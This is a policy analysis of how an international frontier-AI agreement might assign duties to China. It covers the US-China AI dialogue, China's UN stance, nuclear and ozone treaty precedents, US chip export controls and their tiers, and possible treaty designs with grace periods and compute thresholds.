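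Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set risk limits and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing, security and transparency, which did not include a promise to stop at a given level of risk. Neither the Seoul nor the domestic commitments are legally binding.

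In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. China accepted the same principle as the United States, regardless of its income level. But the two leaders set up no way to check whether either side complied.

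At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test frontier models itself, but some of its members did, for example by checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

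The association shows that Beijing will discuss frontier risks outside the UN, its usual venue. It is weaker evidence that Beijing wants special duties. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and they point out that this required no new rules for Chinese developers.

### The dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Biden administration left office without a second round. The talks resumed in New York on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports. The Chinese side called the exchanges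 "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*).

Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, he and President Donald Trump agreed to set up the incident channel and continue the dialogue. The White House said the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

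The dialogue has produced little in public since then. On 8 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date for the first meeting or say whether senior officials would attend, and told a reporter to ask the department in charge (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*). On 10 November Bessent said that the two governments were establishing the channel and that he expected them "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

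The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the next round of the China-US AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the two countries' trade talks. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any results.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the US and China could use the channel, each government would have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as an example.

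Such a channel would probably give China and the United States the same duties. If an AI agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, a warning delayed by China's developing-country status would be useless. At first, China might also receive more warnings than it gave. Both recent incidents VOA describes, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face and another at an Australian government health portal, involved agents built on OpenAI's models.

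Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the meeting.

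The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He may have accepted a military limit in private, but China has not publicly committed to one. The American side has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the overall operation.

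Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. But Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argued in a 2026 Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's remark about testing suggests that the American side is at least willing to compare methods.

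### Why the dialogue has two names

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them the China–US AI Dialogue. The American name comes from Trump, who considers "artificial intelligence" a poor and inaccurate term. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

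The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, it said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could discuss the question as the technology developed. It then continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

The ministry did not explain why. One plausible reason is that China's own initiatives and the UN's work all refer to artificial intelligence, so a new term would separate the dialogue from both. Another is that researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas China describes the dialogue as covering AI's benefits as well as its risks. The difference probably matters little to the discussions, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

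### The UN and smaller groups

When a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with the U.S. would be enough as a framework for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the "main channel" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva in 2024. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

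China is also missing from much of the Western-led work on AI safety. It does not belong to the G7, which wrote a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, or to the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in November 2024. It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement.

China endorsed a call to action on military AI at a 2023 conference in The Hague, but not the more detailed document from the next conference, in Seoul in 2024. It still prefers to involve the UN. In November 2026, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*.

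These absences are mixed evidence about what China wants. It chose not to sign the Seoul statements, but it could not have joined the G7 just by deciding to. It came to Bletchley when Britain invited it, and in Paris it signed a summit declaration that the United States and Britain rejected. China is also one of only five countries with a veto in the UN Security Council. It seems to object to groups that exclude it or write rules without it much more than to special privileges for powerful states.

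Supporting the UN also carries little risk for China for now. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. While he holds that view, the UN is unlikely to adopt rules that bind both American and Chinese laboratories. China can therefore call for global rules without having to decide soon whether it would accept them.

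Foreign Minister Wang Yi has suggested how China could play a special role while still supporting the UN. On 23 October he said that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to work together to develop and govern AI well, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He wanted them to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

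His words are close to the two grounds for common but differentiated responsibilities, capacity and contribution to the problem, and he put China beside the United States on both. He was probably thinking of leadership rather than blame for AI's risks. Even so, China would find it awkward to argue later that it lacked the capacity to meet obligations on frontier AI. The two countries could agree on terms before taking them to the UN, much as their joint climate announcement in 2014 came before the Paris Agreement.

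### A privileged status in the nuclear treaty

China already has a privileged legal status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China did so in October 1964. The other four nuclear-weapon states under the treaty are the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

The treaty bars these five states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept much stricter inspections.

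China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years and criticised it as discriminatory, even though the treaty would have given China privileged status. China joined in March 1992, when the World Bank still classed it as a low-income country. Three months later it signed the UN climate convention as a developing country. The two positions did not conflict legally, because a country's status depended on a past nuclear test under the nuclear treaty and on a list of countries under the climate convention.

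The nuclear treaty also has a separate provision on development, Article IV, which requires members to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". An AI treaty could likewise give China a leading power's duties on dangerous models and still recognise it as a developing country in a chapter on access to AI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets China keep weapons that almost everyone else has to give up. If an AI treaty gave leading powers only extra duties, China would have less reason to want to be counted among them. A right to train models that other countries could not train would be more attractive, but it would also create the kind of exclusive group that China criticises. India has never joined the nuclear treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and would probably object to an AI treaty on the same grounds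 if it were excluded from the privileged group.

### The argument from larger arsenals

In arms control, China has avoided limits without relying on its status as a developing country. In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed China to join talks with Russia on a successor to New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China refused, and Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said in July 2020 that it would be happy to take part if the United States first reduced its nuclear arsenal to China's level.

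SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated that in 2020 the United States had 5,800 warheads, Russia 6,375 and China 320. A common ceiling of 1,550 would have allowed China to expand its arsenal to almost five times its size. An equal percentage cut for all three would have kept China far behind. Either way, inspections could have exposed China's small arsenal to attack.

Trump again raised the idea of nuclear arms talks with Russia and China in August 2025. China's foreign ministry replied that asking China to join was "neither reasonable nor realistic". By then SIPRI put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American one at about 5,200, so the ratio had fallen from about 18 to one to about 9 to one. China's argument that its arsenal is too small for it to join gets weaker as it builds more warheads.

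China has been more open to three-way talks on other nuclear questions. In November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction, among other subjects (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Such risk reduction can mean better communication in a crisis and need not limit anyone's arsenal.

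China could use the same argument against a limit on AI compute. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so Beijing could say that the Americans should reduce theirs first. Unlike a claim to be a developing country, this argument would still apply if China became a high-income country. It would also be easier for the United States to accept, since the Americans would not have to agree that China is developing.

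The argument would be weaker against testing or incident reporting, because a country with fewer chips can still test its most powerful model. Other countries could also use the argument against China. India has far less compute than China and could refuse limits until China cut its own compute.

### What China would gain and lose

China does not appear to have published any comparison of these positions, so the benefits and drawbacks below are inferences from its record and from the two nuclear precedents.

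| Position in an AI agreement | Likely gains for China | Likely costs for China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power | Influence over tests and thresholds; equal standing with the United States; early warning of American incidents | Full duties from the start; more foreign inspection; a weaker claim to speak for countries outside the group |
| Developing country | More time and perhaps some money; common cause with other developing countries | Likely American opposition; less influence over frontier rules; a poor fit with its claim to lead in AI |
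| Leading power on frontier models, developing country on access | Influence over frontier rules without giving up its developing-country identity | American suspicion that it would later use the identity to weaken its duties; pressure to help pay for poorer countries' access |

Lighter duties alone would probably be worth little to China, since only a few of its companies would have to meet the full duties. Its developing-country identity is worth more because China also uses it outside AI. China's 2025 decision at the WTO suggests that it values this identity separately from the benefits attached to it.

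The combined position therefore fits China's record best if a treaty covers testing, security and incidents. If a treaty also limited compute, China might insist on a higher ceiling or more time, and could justify either demand by citing the American lead or its own needs as a developing country.

Beijing may also have no settled preference. No government has presented it with a binding text, and choosing early would give away a bargaining position. Chinese institutions also have different priorities. The foreign ministry promotes the UN, a vice-premier who handles trade leads the talks with Washington, and CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues see a tension between CnAISDA's work on international safety and the leadership's priority of economic growth. Before China joined the Montreal Protocol, its ministries argued over whether to join.

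On the other hand, China's public line has been quite steady. It has called the UN the main channel since at least 2024, and it has stressed reciprocity when talking to the United States. This suggests that Beijing knows how it wants other governments to see it, but it may not have decided which duties it would accept. The incident channel could force it to decide on one of them, because the two governments cannot use the channel until they agree on what China has to report.

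## US export controls as a ranking of countries

The September talks between China and the United States left out American controls on chip exports, which already sort countries into groups. The lower group gets fewer chips under these controls, whereas a treaty would usually give it more time or money. China has been in the bottom group since the controls began in October 2022.

### From a rule on China to three tiers

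The first rule required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, normally refused to grant one. The chip restrictions applied only to chips that exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made chips that exchanged data more slowly and kept selling to China.

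BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It began to count total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries. It would usually approve sales to the UAE or Vietnam, for example, but refuse sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Companies headquartered in China could not buy the chips in third countries either, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS said the two sets of rules restricted China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

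In its last week in office, the Biden administration turned these groups into a worldwide ranking, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025):

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips | Way to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners | Almost unrestricted | Not needed |
| Middle | About 120 | A national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 leading chips | Give Washington security assurances, which doubled the cap |
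| Bottom | China, Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes | BIS presumed that it would refuse | None |

The tiers followed each country's relationship with the United States, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The 18 partners included Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes them as countries that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. But Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle tier.

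The tiers did not depend on income. Singapore was in the middle tier, and China was in the bottom tier with Haiti and the Central African Republic, two countries that would be among the first to get help under most treaties.

The cap did not vary with population either. India and Singapore could each have about 50,000 chips, which was 8 per 1,000 people in Singapore and 0.03 per 1,000 in India. The cap therefore favoured small countries, unlike the Montreal Protocol's per-person limit.

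Companies that met strict security requirements could get chips outside the national caps. Those from the top tier could apply for trusted status across many countries, and those from the middle tier could apply for one country at a time. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shows that companies from China and the rest of the bottom tier could not apply. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that a middle-tier country could improve its access but could not enter the top tier.

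Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* opposed the rule as harmful to American interests. The Diplomat objected to a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries dominated the rest, and doubted that the rule would work.

Nobody ever had to comply with the caps. BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it just before most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. It did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026.

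### What China can buy

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay below the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it. In July the administration said it would approve sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

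In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. A BIS rule the next month replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
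- shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the number that go to American customers for use at home;
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening;
- an independent tester in the United States must check the chips;
- the chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

Under the second condition, American customers would get at least two of these chips for every one that went to China, even if BIS approved every application it could.

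Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, as Mathur reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. Tencent got permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, while Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

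Few of these chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). By August China was also issuing import licences case by case, so each sale needed permission from both governments. China let ByteDance and Tencent bring in some H200s but required each company to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

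Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Financial Express, citing Reuters, says about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The sales and the Hong Kong stock are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not counted most of those chips as sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high. In either case, American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there were waiting for Beijing's permission.

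### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad because the 2023 rules did not clearly forbid it. BIS (2026) said its rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipments.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 Nvidia H100s) to Chinese companies or others from the bottom group. Sites that share work as a single system count together towards the limit. Operators also need a licence to start renting installed chips to such customers above the limit. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts systems that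 only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

The rule scrapped the three tiers but left a ranking in place. Most American allies can still buy chips freely for their own use. BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will reach prohibited users. It can extend the requirement to more countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the UAE faces a licence requirement too, except for transactions between approved companies.

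Ownership also affects access. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to put these chips in a data centre in Johor, but an American company could equip one there without a licence if the supplier sent BIS monthly reports.

The new rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it more authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS now claims that the 2023 rules already covered some rentals, such as those in which a Chinese company uses most of a data centre's compute.

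### The order on foreign nationals

In June 2026 the United States briefly applied a much simpler ranking to AI models when it ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

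The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, instead of trying to separate users by nationality. Reports of a suspension for non-Americans therefore describe the order accurately but understate its effect.

According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence.

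The June order treated British and Chinese users the same. America's allies probably lost more access than China did, because Anthropic did not offer its models in China anyway. The Diffusion Rule included a permanent control on the weights of the most capable closed models, with exceptions for the top tier of countries, but BIS removed that control in November. The United States therefore has no standing list of countries for access to models, although the June order shows that it can restrict a model quickly.

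### How the ranking differs from treaty groups

| | Ozone, trade and climate treaties | US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides a country's group | The parties together, or the country itself | The US government |
| Criterion | Consumption per person, a negotiated list or self-declaration | Relations with the United States, arms embargoes and the risk of diversion |
| What the lower group gets | More time, lighter duties or money | Fewer chips, or none |
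| How a country changes group | New data, its own request or its consent | An American decision |

China is in the bottom group because of the arms embargo the United States imposed after the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China would not end that embargo by testing its models or securing their weights. BIS can still change what China may buy, as it did with the H200, but it can reverse such decisions just as easily. Under the climate convention, by contrast, nobody can move China to another list without China's approval.

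The two systems also create opposite incentives. Developing countries have a reason to keep their status when a treaty gives them money and time, as the dispute in Nairobi showed. Countries in the bottom American group have a strong reason to leave it, but the controls do not specify how they can.

Under the Montreal Protocol, China also received help to replace a harmful technology, whereas the US chip controls deny it a technology that other countries are free to use more of.

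### The ozone treaty's ban on trade

A closer parallel is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in CFCs and halons with countries outside the treaty. In 1993, parties also had to stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

Article 4 also covered technology. Parties agreed to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and not to provide new subsidies, aid or credit for exporting equipment that would help non-parties make them. Without these measures, manufacturers could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to its members.

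The chip controls similarly deny outsiders both the chips and the means of making them. They also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese company cannot easily turn to another country's supplier.

A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining the treaty, as China did, or by showing that it followed its rules without joining. There is no treaty China could join to get Nvidia's best chips.

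The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that refused to join, but they were also giving up the chemicals themselves. The ban kept countries outside the treaty from profiting from the parties' restraint. The United States does not limit its own purchases of AI chips, and its export controls protect its lead as well as guarding against misuse.

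Harmful uses were also easier to separate from harmless ones under the ozone treaty. Article 4 exempted equipment for recycling ozone-depleting chemicals and for producing alternatives. The American exemption for recommendation systems has a similar purpose but is much narrower, because the same chips can be used in a hospital or to train a frontier model.

### National security and its limits

The American case for the controls starts from the fact that the same model can have civilian and military uses. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build. Once chips are in China, the United States has little ability to check what they are used for.

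China accuses the United States of overstretching the concept of national security to hold back Chinese development. China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that a trade body could not judge its security interests.

The terms for the H200 partly support China's complaint. The 25 per cent that the Treasury collects does not reduce any threat the chip poses to American security. Kessler defended the sales partly on commercial grounds, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

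Approval records show that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to the Chinese military. The former US official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). The share is less striking because three of the companies, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were not on the list when BIS approved their licences. The fourth, Tencent, was already listed and accounted for about 17 per cent.

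These decisions show that Washington weighs security against sales, but they do not show that the danger is invented. McGuire objects that the controls are too loose. The security case is strongest for restricting large clusters that could train a frontier model, and weaker for a worldwide ranking that put Portugal below Spain.

### What the controls do to bargaining

The United States can offer to loosen its export controls in negotiations with China, and the two governments have traded such measures before. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in return China suspended new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic products. An AI agreement could include a similar exchange, in which the United States gives China access to chips if China accepts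 limits or inspections.

The H200 decision does not seem to have been an exchange of that kind. The United States attached commercial and security conditions to the sales, but China made no public promise about frontier AI in return.

Beijing's import limits make the offer look less valuable. If Beijing is holding back chips that Washington has already approved, it may not concede much for permission to buy more. But Chinese companies sought millions of H200s and have smuggled or rented large numbers of other chips, so they seem to want American hardware much more than their government wants them to depend on it.

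Washington changes its export controls so often that Beijing has good reason to question how long any promise of chips would last. Between April and August 2025, the H20 chip went from freely exportable to restricted to available for a fee. The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

China's alternative to buying American chips is to make its own. James reports that domestic chips have come to dominate the Chinese market. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, before the US controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy from local suppliers. As those suppliers improve, American permission to buy chips will be worth less in a negotiation.

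The controls also help China find allies. Four of the five countries BIS added in November are in Southeast Asia, and the fifth is Brazil. Their companies now face extra paperwork because of what Chinese customers might do with the chips. Beijing can present this as evidence that American controls obstruct developing countries in general, although much of Southeast Asia's data centre boom depended on Chinese demand.

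The controls matter most to negotiations over limits on compute. If a treaty set the same ceiling for every country's training runs, an American company could reach it with chips it bought freely, while a Chinese company would have to use slower domestic chips or apply to two governments for better ones. China could reasonably argue that those terms are unequal. It could also cite the London Amendment, which tied developing countries' compliance to the help they received.

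The United States could reasonably reply that if it supplied the chips first and China then secretly broke the ceiling, it could not take the chips back. It would want inspections in place before it relaxed the controls, while China would want the chips before it accepted inspections.

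## Ways a differentiated AI agreement could treat China

A treaty on frontier AI could give China full duties from the first day or a ten-year delay, depending on what its drafters count. The table applies five possible designs to China and four other countries. The country list copies the one in the 1992 climate convention. The per-person test is modelled on the Montreal Protocol and uses a limit of 8 H100-equivalents per 1,000 people. The last design shares costs by the UN budget scale.

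| | Country list | Per-person test with a ten-year delay | National pledges above a common floor | Threshold for each model | Equal frontier duties, unequal payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | General duties only | Ten-year delay | The floor now, plus its own pledge | Full duties for its frontier developers | Full frontier duties; pays about 20% of the budget; no aid |
| United States | Full duties | Full duties now | The floor now, plus its own pledge | Full duties for its frontier developers | Full frontier duties; pays 22%; no aid |
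| India | General duties only | Ten-year delay | The floor now, plus its own pledge | None unless a developer there crosses the threshold | Frontier duties only if a developer crosses the threshold; pays about 1%; can get aid |
| UAE | General duties only | Full duties once it runs about 200 megawatts of AI chips | The floor now, plus its own pledge | None unless a developer there crosses the threshold | Frontier duties only if a developer crosses the threshold; pays less than 1%; no aid |
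| Kenya | General duties only | Ten-year delay | The floor, perhaps with help | None unless a developer there crosses the threshold | Frontier duties only if a developer crosses the threshold; pays less than 0.1%; can get aid |

Kenya has about 57 million people and no frontier developer. The first two designs nevertheless treat it exactly like China.

### A list of countries

If an AI agreement used the climate treaty's lists of countries, China would have only the obligations that every party has, such as submitting a general report on its AI industry. The United States would almost certainly refuse those terms. The US Senate opposed a climate agreement of that kind in 1997, when China was much further from being a rival.

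Negotiators could instead list the countries that train frontier models. The United States and China would top the list, and China would have full duties without being classified as a developed country. Beijing might find this easier to accept than a move into the developed group, although it would still object to a list that other governments could change without its consent.

The list would quickly become outdated. Finke cites an estimate that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If the parties met once a year, a country could build one between meetings and have no frontier duties until the next meeting.

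Companies could also get around a list by training models in a country that was not on it, much as Chinese companies already rent chips in Malaysia. To prevent this, the duties would have to apply to companies from listed countries wherever they train models, as well as to training within those countries.

An expiry date would help keep the country lists from becoming outdated. Each list could last three years, and if the parties failed to agree on a new one, every country would take on full duties. China could still block a new list, but unlike under the climate convention, it could not keep lighter duties by doing so.

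### A per-person test with a grace period

China would easily pass the per-person test, so its frontier duties would not begin for ten years. The United States would object, and so would the UAE and Singapore, which could soon lose their delay. India would have good reason to support the test.

The delay would also attract developers from countries without one. Kenya could host about 460,000 H100-equivalents before reaching its limit, more than five times the capacity of the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. An American or Chinese laboratory could build several data centres the size of Horinger in Kenya and train there without frontier duties.

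How much could change in ten years? One common measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute and the American developer Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a delay multiplies it by:

growth = 2<sup>delay ÷ doubling time</sup>

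If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it will double 30 times in ten years, growing by a factor of 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion. Models that start with 16-hour tasks would be succeeded by models that can do tasks of 17 billion hours, or more than eight million years of full-time work.

That is not a reliable forecast. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so researchers cannot properly check even the starting point. Developers could also run short of chips, electricity or ideas. Task length is a poor guide to danger too, since a model could get much better at long programming jobs without getting better at designing a virus.

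But a ten-year delay would be very long even if progress were much slower:

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times | 8 times |
| 10 years | 1.07 billion times | 145,000 times | 1,024 times |

Another objection to the delay does not depend on any of these rates. A kilogram of CFC-11 did roughly as much damage in 2009 as in 1989, so negotiators could estimate how much extra time for developing countries would harm the ozone layer. Negotiators of an AI agreement could not make a similar estimate for models that nobody has built yet.

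### When a delay makes sense

Some governments do need more time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no South African law, guidance or strategy specific to general-purpose models, and South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. If a country with South Africa's universities and regulators starts from so little, many poorer ones will need years to train staff and pass laws.

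Cai and Guan recommend three phases for countries with weak institutions. Governments would start with basic data protection, transparent public procurement and training for regulators. They would then build local datasets and supervised settings for trying out AI systems. They would evaluate models and govern high-risk systems only in the last phase. Cai and Guan warn that a country without a working data protection law might otherwise have its few officials filling in forms.

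This order is sensible for most domestic regulation, but it would be dangerous if a foreign company could train a frontier model in the country during the first phase. An exception would have to start that company's duties earlier.

The strictest published proposal shows where extra time would be fairly safe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft gives every country 120 days to find all groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move them to declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university or a bank might own that many.

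Kenya could reasonably ask for two years to find them all, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to reach the draft's training-run limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Two years would be far too long for a site the size of Horinger, whose chips could reach that limit in less than nine hours.

China cannot easily make Kenya's argument. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites China's existing rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-generated content. A government that already enforces such rules does not need ten years to set up a regulator. China might need some extra time for duties on consumer protection or public procurement, which other countries could grant without much risk.

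If Beijing insisted on a short delay for frontier duties too, the treaty could include a standstill. Until the duties applied, no Chinese developer could train a model with more compute than China's largest declared run. The Montreal Protocol similarly capped Article 5 parties' consumption of controlled substances during their delay. A compute standstill would be a weaker safeguard because models can improve without more compute.

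### National pledges above a common floor

Under this design, every country would meet a few minimum duties and choose the rest itself. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements. The UN's scientific panel and national regulators would help write it. The proposal is for a non-binding UN dialogue, but a treaty could use the same elements as its minimum duties.

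China would have to meet the agreement's minimum obligations from the start. Beyond those, it could pledge measures it already has, such as the testing and security commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in 2024. It would not have to say whether it was a developed country, because no obligation would depend on that status.

The choice of measure would matter a great deal. China's carbon-intensity pledges let its total emissions keep growing. An AI pledge to test 95 per cent of new models would have a similar flaw, because a developer could test 19 minor models and leave out its most powerful one.

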